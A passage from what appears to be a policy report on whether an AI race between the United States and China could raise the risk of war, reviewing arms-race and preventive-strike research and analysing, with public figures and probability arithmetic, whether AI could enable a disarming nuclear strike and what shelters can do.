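The disagreement was partly about definitions. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several and found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and war whichever measure of arms races and set of disputes she used. With Diehl's measure and 257 disputes between major states, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 percent). Removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed the results little. She also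 found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had coded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

Sample's estimate is the most credible of the three because it doesn't depend on one choice of data. It is much less alarming than Wallace's. About a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and more than half of the wars were not preceded by an arms race.

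People who favour arming could reply that these studies miss its main benefit, because a dispute that a build-up deters never enters a list of disputes. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addresses this problem by identifying arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, and then checking what followed. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what deterrence would predict.

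But the finding most relevant to the United States and China, from Sample (2002), *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, is that the link between build-ups and escalation disappears for major states after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons may have ended the link, or major states may have fought too few wars since 1945 for anyone to detect one. Sample also found that territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than others under nearly all conditions, so Taiwan would be a dangerous issue even without an AI race.

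### Rivalry as a common cause

Countries arm against each other because they already expect trouble, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 disputes between bitter rivals and 200 between other states. The rivals are in an arms race in 80 of their disputes, and the other states in 20 of theirs. Whether or not there is a race, 20 percent of the rivals' disputes become wars, as do 5 percent of the others. Wars then follow 17 of the 100 disputes with an arms race (17 percent), compared with 13 of the 200 without one (6.5 percent). That gap is not far from the one Sample found, even though arms races have no effect in this example.

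Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample (1998), in *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, found that build-ups still went with a higher chance of war after accounting for the issue in dispute, the countries' history of disputes, the balance of power and how heavily each was spending on defence. The link also remained when Gibler and colleagues used a statistical model meant to allow for hostility that causes both the race and the war. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), found that arms races were associated with war between rivals, but saw little sign of this among other states.

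None of these studies could measure how much two governments distrusted each other in a given year, so distrust could still be a hidden cause of both arms races and wars. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) found races most likely where stakes and uncertainty are high, as in territorial rivalries or a new leader's first years in office. Those conditions could also lead to war through miscalculation, even if the weapons themselves played no part.

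Strachan suggests in *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War* that the pre-1914 arms race between Britain and France may have reflected their imperial rivalry, which they eased by settling colonial disputes. He considers Britain's later competition with Germany more genuinely a naval race. Limiting ships might have helped with Germany but done little with France.

The same question applies to AI. Slowing the competition would do little to prevent a war if it is mainly a symptom of the quarrel over Taiwan and leadership in Asia, but it would help more if the competition itself is making each side more afraid. The studies suggest that arms races have some effect of their own, since the link with war remains after controlling for other factors, but they don't support an effect nearly as large as the one in Wallace's figures.

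### Allison's sixteen rising powers

Graham Allison of Harvard collected 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. In *Destined for War* (2017), he reported that 12 had ended in war. He calls this danger Thucydides's trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since the 1990s.

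Sixteen cases are so few that, even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for 12 out of 16 would run from 48 to 93 percent. The sample isn't random, because Allison drew on historians' accounts, and a rivalry that ended in a great war attracts more historians than a rise that nobody resisted. It is also unclear what counts as a case. Britain's dealings with Germany could be one case or two, since, as Joseph Nye pointed out, Britain let Prussia build a powerful German empire in the nineteenth century and fought that empire decades later.

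Some of the pairings are also doubtful. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain. But in 1914 German generals were especially worried about Russia, whose army they expected to become too strong for them within about three years. On that reading, Germany expected to decline relative to Russia, and the war looks more like a commitment problem than a challenger overtaking a leader. In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was several times larger, after a US oil embargo forced it to choose between retreating and running out of fuel.

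Only two of the cases fall after 1945. Both were peaceful, but one was among allies, so the Cold War is the only rivalry on the list between nuclear-armed great powers that treated each other as enemies. One such case cannot support an estimate of a 75 percent chance of war between the United States and China. The cases do show that leaders have often gone to war during large shifts in power, which makes the theory of preventive war harder to dismiss as purely academic.

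### When states attack weapons programmes

The closest precedent for bombing a rival's data centres is bombing its nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. According to FORRT's replication atlas entry on the paper, other researchers have reproduced the result on past fighting from the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but does not test the judgement about which attack plans were serious.

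Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials, mostly during wars already under way. British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. But Israel raided Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 when no war was in progress, to stop a nuclear programme. The 1981 raid killed eleven people, and neither raid started a larger war. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

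Governments have also considered attacks on nuclear programmes without carrying them out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but the government called it off at the last minute. In 1994 the United States considered attacking facilities in North Korea's nuclear programme, and Defense Secretary William Perry later wrote that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". Diplomacy produced a temporary settlement instead.

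The countries in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data could not retaliate with nuclear weapons of their own, so the findings are not evidence that governments ignore retaliation. Fuhrmann writes that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. He mentions only one actual attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, Iraq's firing of Scud missiles toward the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1991, and the missiles came nowhere near it.

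### Two programmes the United States left alone

American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union soon after 1945. Gentile, writing on postwar air strategy, says the idea became widespread but leaders were often cryptic about it because it offended an American ideal of never striking first. Such a war would also have been very large. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win.

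American officials continued to discuss preventive war after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to bring about peace, and the government disowned the remark. President Eisenhower wondered in a 1953 memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. His administration later rejected preventive war as a policy.

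China was a much easier target because it had only a few nuclear facilities and no bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace the options American officials considered. Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s, and he mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. His administration tried to recruit the Soviet Union for joint action, but Khrushchev refused. The CIA and the Pentagon then looked at covert options, including a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

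Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, did much to change the discussion. By late 1963 he had concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in East Asia. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes documents in which he later warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme and that China could rebuild it. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. The president, who was running for election and wanted to avoid a war with China, did not order one, and China tested its bomb on October 16.

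The case fits the theory well. Analysis suggested that the shift in power would be small and that an attack would be unreliable and have serious consequences. But Kennedy had called the threat intolerable before anyone did that analysis, and he never saw Johnson's study. A president who took the same view of a rival's AI might have only months to find out whether it was right.

The Soviet Union also considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border fighting of 1969. That makes three pairs of great powers since 1945 in which one considered attacking the other's nuclear programme and then held back. Three cases are too few to be comforting, because even if the chance of an attack had been 50 percent each time, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of restraint in all three.

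### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

The great powers have not fought a war against one another since the Korean War ended in 1953, or since 1945 if China was not yet a great power when it fought the United States in Korea. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this reflects a real decline in war, which he attributed to trade, democracy, international organisations and changing attitudes. He doubted that nuclear weapons contributed much to it.

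Computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the claim in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He used data on wars between 1823 and 2003 to simulate a world in which the underlying risk of war never changed. The two world wars and the relative calm that followed were both within the range that the simulations commonly produced. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of conflicts with the number of opportunities for conflict and found no general decline apart from a drop after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars, once started, have become less likely to grow very large.

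A rough version of the test uses only Nye's count of ten general wars in about four centuries, or 2.5 per century. If such wars begin at random at a constant rate, the chance of T years without one is e^(−0.025T), which is 13 percent for the 81 years since 1945. Researchers commonly require a chance below 5 percent before they rule out luck, which would take 120 years without a general war, until 2065. Europe had already gone 99 years without one when the First World War began.

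The rate of general war may have fallen even though the peace falls short of that threshold. If the rate had dropped after 1945 to a quarter of its earlier level, an 81-year peace would have had a 60 percent chance of occurring, so the peace favours that hypothesis over no change by between four and five to one. Eighty-one years of peace could not provide much stronger evidence, because they favour even the hypothesis that general war has become impossible over no change by only 7.6 to one. Pinker's case therefore has to rest mostly on his explanations for the peace, and Clauset accepts that his own result does not refute them.

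The same figures give two starting points for estimating the risk today. At the old rate, the chance of a general war beginning in any decade is 22 percent. Based only on the 81 years since 1945, which had no general wars, the chance is about 6 percent per decade, using a common statistical correction that treats zero as half an event. Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to start nearer the lower figure, though neither figure includes any effect of AI.

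### How far AI resembles these technologies

Almost everything in these data is something that governments bought and others could roughly count, such as battleships or reactors. Critics cited by Hatz point out that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that companies do much of the development. Wallace's index would miss most of an AI race because it is based on military spending, which doesn't include data centres that companies build with their own money.

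Arms races were hard to define even for ordinary weapons. The strategist Colin Gray proposed a widely used definition in 1971, but after reviewing 25 years of research he concluded that nobody could usefully define the term, according to the security policy outlet War on the Rocks. Nioutsikos argues that finding a mutual build-up in spending data is only a first step, and that researchers must then establish why each side was arming. Motives are especially hard to establish with AI, because a company may build a data centre just to sell chatbots, but Chinese officials have to allow for what else the same chips could do.

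The space race may be a better comparison in some respects. It ended without a war, and Hatz cites a study by Barnhart that uses it to show how far prestige can drive competition over technology. But losing the race to the Moon did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival, whereas some people expect that losing a race to superintelligence would threaten a country's survival.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes are a better guide to AI than the arms race statistics. Civilian ownership would not protect a data centre, since Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and international inspectors were monitoring. The number of targets matters more than who owns them. Iraq and Syria each had a single facility whose loss would cripple the programme, while American AI companies have many data centres and can copy their software between them. Harvard's Belfer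 Center warns that attacks on nuclear sites can lead a country to continue its programme in secret and give outsiders a false sense of security. Attacks on AI programmes could do the same.

Intelligence about AI programmes would probably also be worse than it was about nuclear ones. American analysts had aerial photographs of China's nuclear plants, yet they were surprised when its first bomb used uranium instead of plutonium. Those plants had a known purpose, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running.

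## Engineering analysis: whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

No government has tried to destroy another great power's nuclear arsenal, so there is little historical evidence on whether AI could make such an attack succeed. Analysts instead break the attack into tasks and ask which ones AI would make easier and how the defender could respond. Governments keep much of the relevant information secret, so the public analysis is rough, but published figures are enough to identify the main difficulties.

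### The arsenals and how each country bases them

The estimates below are for 2026. Most come from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) gives the count of Chinese launchers, and *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) gives the split between Russian silos and mobile launchers.

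| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 400, all in silos | 126 in silos, 198 on mobile launchers | 475 launchers, mostly silos, not all loaded |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | a smaller fleet |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | some |

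The United States relies most on its submarines, which carry about 970 of its deployed warheads. Its 400 silo missiles carry one warhead each. Russia divides its warheads more evenly, with about 890 on land-based missiles and 700 on submarines. It keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes.

China stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. In 2020 it began building three large silo fields in its northern deserts, and the Pentagon believes more than 100 of the 320 silos now hold missiles. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

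China stores its warheads separately from its missiles, so the number ready to use would depend on when an attack came. A surprise attack in peacetime might face only a few dozen ready warheads, while an attack during a crisis could face hundreds. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of tension, which would give crews time to fit the warheads. They consider it impossible to stop China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, since it can disperse launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas.

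### Arms limits and missile defence in 2026

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Since it expired, the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons have had no limits for the first time since 1972 (Knox 2026, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*). Russia offered to keep to the caps for another year, but the United States refused and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia then said it would still respect the caps as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. China was never a party to the treaty.

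Russia could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent using warheads it already has, according to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It could arm its bombers within hours or days, but loading the submarines fully could take months, and the land-based missiles several years.

American missile defences are small by comparison. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists 44 US interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If their failures are independent, firing four at one warhead gives a 96 percent chance of stopping it, and there are enough interceptors to do this for 11 warheads.

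The Trump administration wants to build a much larger shield called Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. The orbital layer could need thousands of weapons that do not yet exist, as Scoles reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. The Pentagon puts the total cost at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office at $1.2 trillion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). The programme's head warned that Golden Dome would probably end without extra funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

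The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes Golden Dome's aim as stopping attacks on the country's leadership and attacks by "rogue" states. That is far easier than stopping everything Russia or China could launch. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, doubt that the United States could build the system at all.

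### How many weapons would survive

Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the chance per launcher rises to 99 percent, one survives on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.9 percent per launcher.

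The attacker can also aim two warheads at each launcher. If each warhead has a 0.95 chance of destroying its target, the attack would destroy a given launcher 99.75 percent of the time and all 100 about 78 percent of the time. Industrial scale starts to matter here, because two warheads for each of China's 475 launchers would take 950 of the roughly 1,370 that the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles, leaving about 420 for every other Chinese target and for deterring Russia.

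A second warhead makes up for a first that fails to explode, but it achieves nothing if both are aimed at a decoy or at a place the launcher left an hour earlier. These shared, or correlated, failures change the odds considerably. Suppose the attacker's tracking system has a 90 percent chance of working, in which case each launcher is destroyed with probability 0.999, and a 10 percent chance of being fooled by the defender, in which case the probability falls to 0.51. On average the attacker still destroys 95 launchers out of 100. But it now has an 81 percent chance of destroying them all, compared with 0.6 percent if the failures were independent, and a 10 percent chance of leaving about 49.

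So correlation makes a perfect strike much more likely, but it also makes a disastrous failure more likely. In the first example, the attacker could expect to lose a few cities. In the second, it would probably lose none but might lose dozens. The outcome would depend on whether the tracking system was reliable, which the attacker could learn only by attacking.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

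An attacker already knows where its enemy's missile silos are, but the missiles in them might launch before the attacker's warheads land. AI might help the attacker most by finding submarines and mobile launchers.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed the difficulty of finding submarines in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. AI could help by combining many faint signals. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a surface wake that satellite radar might pick up. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes an attacker that also has satellites with lidar, which measures depth using pulses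 of light and could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Satellites would reveal a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it from there.

Submarine crews and their governments would adapt. They could play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, feed false data to sensors, or stay near home, where their own forces could destroy the drones. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays an unusual suggestion for what to do if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans. The United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could reach them.

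A defender can still fall behind for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond. Winter-Levy says that the American advantage never amounted to the ability to disarm the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks it came closer than most people realise, and cites a secret 1983 study which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Either way, the slow Soviet response suggests that a threatened state may not always repair its defences in time.

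The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment. If eight were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one survived. An American submarine normally carries about 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, so even one survivor could destroy dozens of cities.

Finding mobile launchers is closer to what AI already does well. Satellites collect more pictures than analysts can examine, and public military parades provide plenty of images for training an AI to recognise launchers. Faster analysis would leave a launcher less time to move before a warhead arrived. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h in any direction, analysts need 30 minutes to spot it, and the missile flies for another 30 without changing course. The launcher could then be anywhere within about 5,000 square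 kilometres. If AI made the analysis instant, the area would shrink to about 1,260. If the missile were also fired from a submarine ten minutes away, it would shrink to about 140.

But the defender has cheap countermeasures. Doubling a launcher's speed would make each of those areas four times as large. Crews can hide launchers under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. If China added nine convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers, the attacker would have 1,000 targets instead of 100. China could also shoot down the satellites in a crisis, though that would be highly provocative.

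With mobile launchers, the defender can probably adapt faster than the attacker, because netting and decoys take much less time to produce than a constellation of satellites. Both sides adapt more slowly in the contest over submarines. A navy can change its patrol routes quickly, but the next American missile submarine is already about 17 months late, and a country whose submarines turned out to be too noisy could be exposed for a decade.

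### Intercepting the missiles that remain

A missile shield could make up for an imperfect disarming strike by intercepting the surviving warheads when they were launched in retaliation. Shelters would also reduce the damage, but the debate about AI has concentrated on interceptors. If 90 warheads survived and the shield had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, nine would get through on average. With a 99 percent chance, the average would be about one, and the chance of stopping all 90 would be about 40 percent.

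Long-range missiles spend most of their flight coasting through space, where light decoys travel along with the warheads. The two are hard for sensors to tell apart, so the defender has to waste interceptors on decoys. AI could help if it had good training data, but the other side controls what that data looks like and could alter its missile tests to mislead the AI.

Interceptors in orbit would try to avoid the problem by hitting a rocket in the first few minutes, before it releases anything. But satellites circle the Earth, so only a small fraction are near a launch site when needed. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, puts the number of interceptors needed to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 at more than 1,600. Modern missiles with faster boosters would require many more.

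Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, they could stop about 62 missiles fired together from one area. China's largest silo field has 120 silos, and stopping a missile from each would take at least 192,000 interceptors. A shield of the size Pimpale imagines might therefore stop the missiles left after a very successful first strike, but China could overwhelm it if most of one field survived.

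The price of interceptors also matters. Pimpale uses the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At that price, 100,000 interceptors would cost $1 trillion. If AI cut the price to $100,000, they would cost $10 billion, which a superpower could easily afford. But if each additional missile in the same field requires 1,600 more orbiting interceptors, one side could still force the other to spend $160 million by adding a $1 million missile. The lower price would make a shield affordable against a fixed number of surviving missiles, but expanding the shield would still cost more than adding missiles.

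Cheaper launch does not solve the cost problem either. Interceptors account for most of the cost of a shield in orbit, according to Albon (2025) in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, so AI would have to make the interceptors themselves cheap.

A country that feared a shield would have years to respond while its rival built it. It could add warheads to existing missiles or use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre unpredictably. It could also avoid missiles by using torpedoes like Russia's Poseidon or by smuggling in small bombs. Smuggling is plausible, since Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack its airfields. Russia also claims to have flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 14,000 kilometres in October 2025, though Kristensen and Korda think the missile is probably several years from deployment.

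### Disabling the command system

An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts and, above all, find flaws in software. It would do little against the deepest bunkers, which can be 700 metres underground, because an attacker may be unable to destroy them even if it knows exactly where they are.

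States can isolate command networks from the internet, run backups on different software, and use printed code tables that hackers cannot read remotely. They can also arrange retaliation in advance. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership had been killed.

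China may be more exposed than Russia. Its government describes its nuclear command as highly centralised, and crews would have to take most of its warheads out of storage before using them. A cyberattack that delayed this by a few hours could help an attacker more than the same delay would in Russia, where the missiles are already armed.

An attacker could also act fastest through a cyberattack. Software can be copied in seconds, and the defender may not know about the flaw it exploits until the attack begins. A cyberattack is therefore the most likely cause of a sudden, widespread failure. Yet the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored communications. The attacker also could not test its software on the real network, because being discovered might start a war.

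### The case that a large AI lead would be enough

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. An attacker has to keep the defender from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let a leading state work on all these problems at once.

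In his longer analysis, Pimpale finds a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible scenario. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison, where they are easy targets, and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while he estimates that leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. A missile shield would then intercept the few missiles that survived the attack. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

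The tenfold saving is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between 49 and 69 percent of their money on research, administration and sales, and the rest on production and launches. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

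Pimpale answers that components are expensive partly because their makers do a lot of research and testing for a small number of sales. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Savings on research and testing could therefore spread through the supply chain. But somebody would still have to test the hardware, build the factories and operate the finished system, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed things up. His forecast for programming may be too slow, because AI agents can already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but faster programming wouldn't get the factories built any sooner.

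*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts more weight on speed, arguing that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived gradually enough for each side to adapt. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had suddenly acquired modern missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. A superintelligence that automated military research could create a similar gap. The essay predicts that a leading state would combine methods, for instance using assassinations and cyberattacks to delay retaliation, destroying most of its rival's weapons and intercepting the rest. It also suggests that AI could help manipulate foreign leaders or wear their countries down through a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war.

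The author thinks a large lead in AI would "probably not" let the United States undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry with which to respond. Russia's arsenal is much larger than China's, but it has almost no ability to compete in AI, and the author thinks it could eventually lose its influence through economic decline, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time, which helps only if the country can use it to develop or obtain AI.

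### The case that it would not

Fearon's main objection is that too many things would have to go right. A disarming strike involves thousands of steps, from detecting a submarine to detonating a warhead over it. If 1,000 steps were all essential and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that every one worked would be 37 percent. An attacker would build in backups, so the real odds could be better. But the attacker could only estimate how well those backups would work together, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation before a war.

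Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon discusses. An attacker would need to combine readings from many different sensors into one picture of where all the weapons were. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this problem may be intractable even for quantum computers, and that defenders can make the problem as hard as they like by adding decoys.

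Geist's argument probably proves less than it seems to. Results about intractable problems often concern exact solutions in the hardest cases, while an attacker might need only a good approximation. Finding the launchers might not be hard at all if the defender rarely moved them and had few decoys. The argument is most convincing when the defender is actively trying to deceive the attacker. The survival arithmetic then matters too, because an approximation that finds 95 percent of the launchers is excellent by most standards but still misses five of every hundred.

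Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many countermeasures are simple. A defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to put netting over a road. Lalwani also asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president would have no independent way to check the claim and would risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

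### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides accept that AI would improve tracking, missile defence and cyberattacks. They differ mainly over how long the leader would have before its rival responded. Pimpale estimates that a state could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. But he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Unless the lead grew, China would have similar AI well before the United States finished building the satellites and interceptors. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because a better AI can help develop the next one and companies may get better at keeping secrets.

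Recent weapons programmes do not suggest that the leader in AI would also build weapons faster. Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. China built most of its 320 desert silos within a few years. AI might remove many of the delays in design and paperwork, but it would remove some for the defender too.

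The other large disagreement is over how much cheap production would help an attacker. Building more warheads, satellites and interceptors helps make up for those that fail independently, but it helps less against deception. Suppose an attacking missile costs $1 million and a good decoy costs $50,000. Even if AI cut the cost of the missile to $100,000, a decoy would still cost half as much, and the defender might use AI to make decoys cheaper too. The attacker gains the advantage only if its sensors can tell decoys from real launchers, and it would still have to decide whether to trust those sensors.

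Pimpale's case is therefore strongest for a surprise attack on a country that has neglected its forces and has no good AI. It is much weaker against a country that notices years of construction in orbit and prepares, as Russia and China seem more likely to do because both watch American missile defence closely. The greatest uncertainty is over cyberattack and fully automated factories. A sudden advance in either could invalidate estimates based on how slowly governments have built weapons in the past.

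### Why partial gains are dangerous in a crisis

Fearon thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely when no crisis is under way, even if AI improves its chance of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Suppose a government expects 100 warheads to hit its country if the enemy attacks first, and 90 if it attacks first itself. If it wants only to limit the damage, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 90 percent. Now suppose AI helps it find more of the enemy's launchers, so that only 30 warheads would hit its country if it attacked first. The threshold for attacking would then fall to 30 percent. Thirty warheads would still be a catastrophe, and no sane government would choose that in peacetime. But in a severe crisis, leaders might well put the chance of an enemy attack above 30 percent.

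The enemy can do the same calculation, and the other side's better odds give it a reason to strike sooner. The calculation leaves out many reasons real leaders would hesitate, including the hope that the crisis would pass. Even so, the danger can rise long before either side could disarm the other.

Russia could also mistake spying for preparation for war. Its published nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical infrastructure would disrupt its nuclear response. An American agency that entered a Russian command network only to spy might appear to be preparing to disable it. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, worries about this kind of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other sees a bigger threat than intended. She expects AI to make it worse because it shortens the time for decisions and because Russian and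 Western governments have different ideas of what deterrence involves. Her argument is conceptual and does not show how often such escalation would happen.

Pimpale expects governments that fear for their deterrents to react before anyone has finished building the systems he describes. They would enlarge their arsenals, threaten each other's satellites, and target the AI and chip industries behind the new weapons. They would also rely more on launching their missiles on warning of an attack. The Pentagon believes China is already moving toward this policy, and says China's satellites can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. If an attack from a nearby submarine took ten minutes and the warning came as quickly, Chinese leaders would have about six minutes to decide whether it was real.

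Launching on warning makes it harder to destroy missiles on the ground, but easier to start a war by mistake. Decoys, tunnels and extra submarines protect a deterrent without giving leaders less time to think. They are safest to add in peacetime, because a country that disperses its launchers during a crisis may appear to be preparing to use them.

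## Survival studies: what shelters can and cannot do

If a state struck first, shelters could reduce the harm from any retaliation. Unlike interceptors in orbit, they already exist in large numbers. They protect people well against radioactive fallout but only partly against blast and fire, and they do not prevent hunger, which might kill more people than the explosions.

### What kills people in a nuclear attack

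The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) uses a 10-kiloton bomb exploding at ground level in a city as its main example. Such a bomb is about two-thirds as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Within 0.8 km of the explosion, few buildings remain standing, and the few survivors would mostly be in places like subway tunnels and underground garages. Between 0.8 and 1.6 km, the blast destroys most wooden houses but leaves reinforced concrete buildings standing. Flying glass injures people out to about 5 km. A bomb ten times as powerful does the same damage only about twice as far away.

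The heat arrives first, as a flash that burns exposed skin up to a few kilometres away and starts fires. A wall blocks the flash but does not stop the fires. The United States has 139 burn centres with about 1,800 beds between them, so one small bomb could fill them all. The explosion also gives off radiation in its first minute, but this radiation causes few casualties beyond about 1.6 km.

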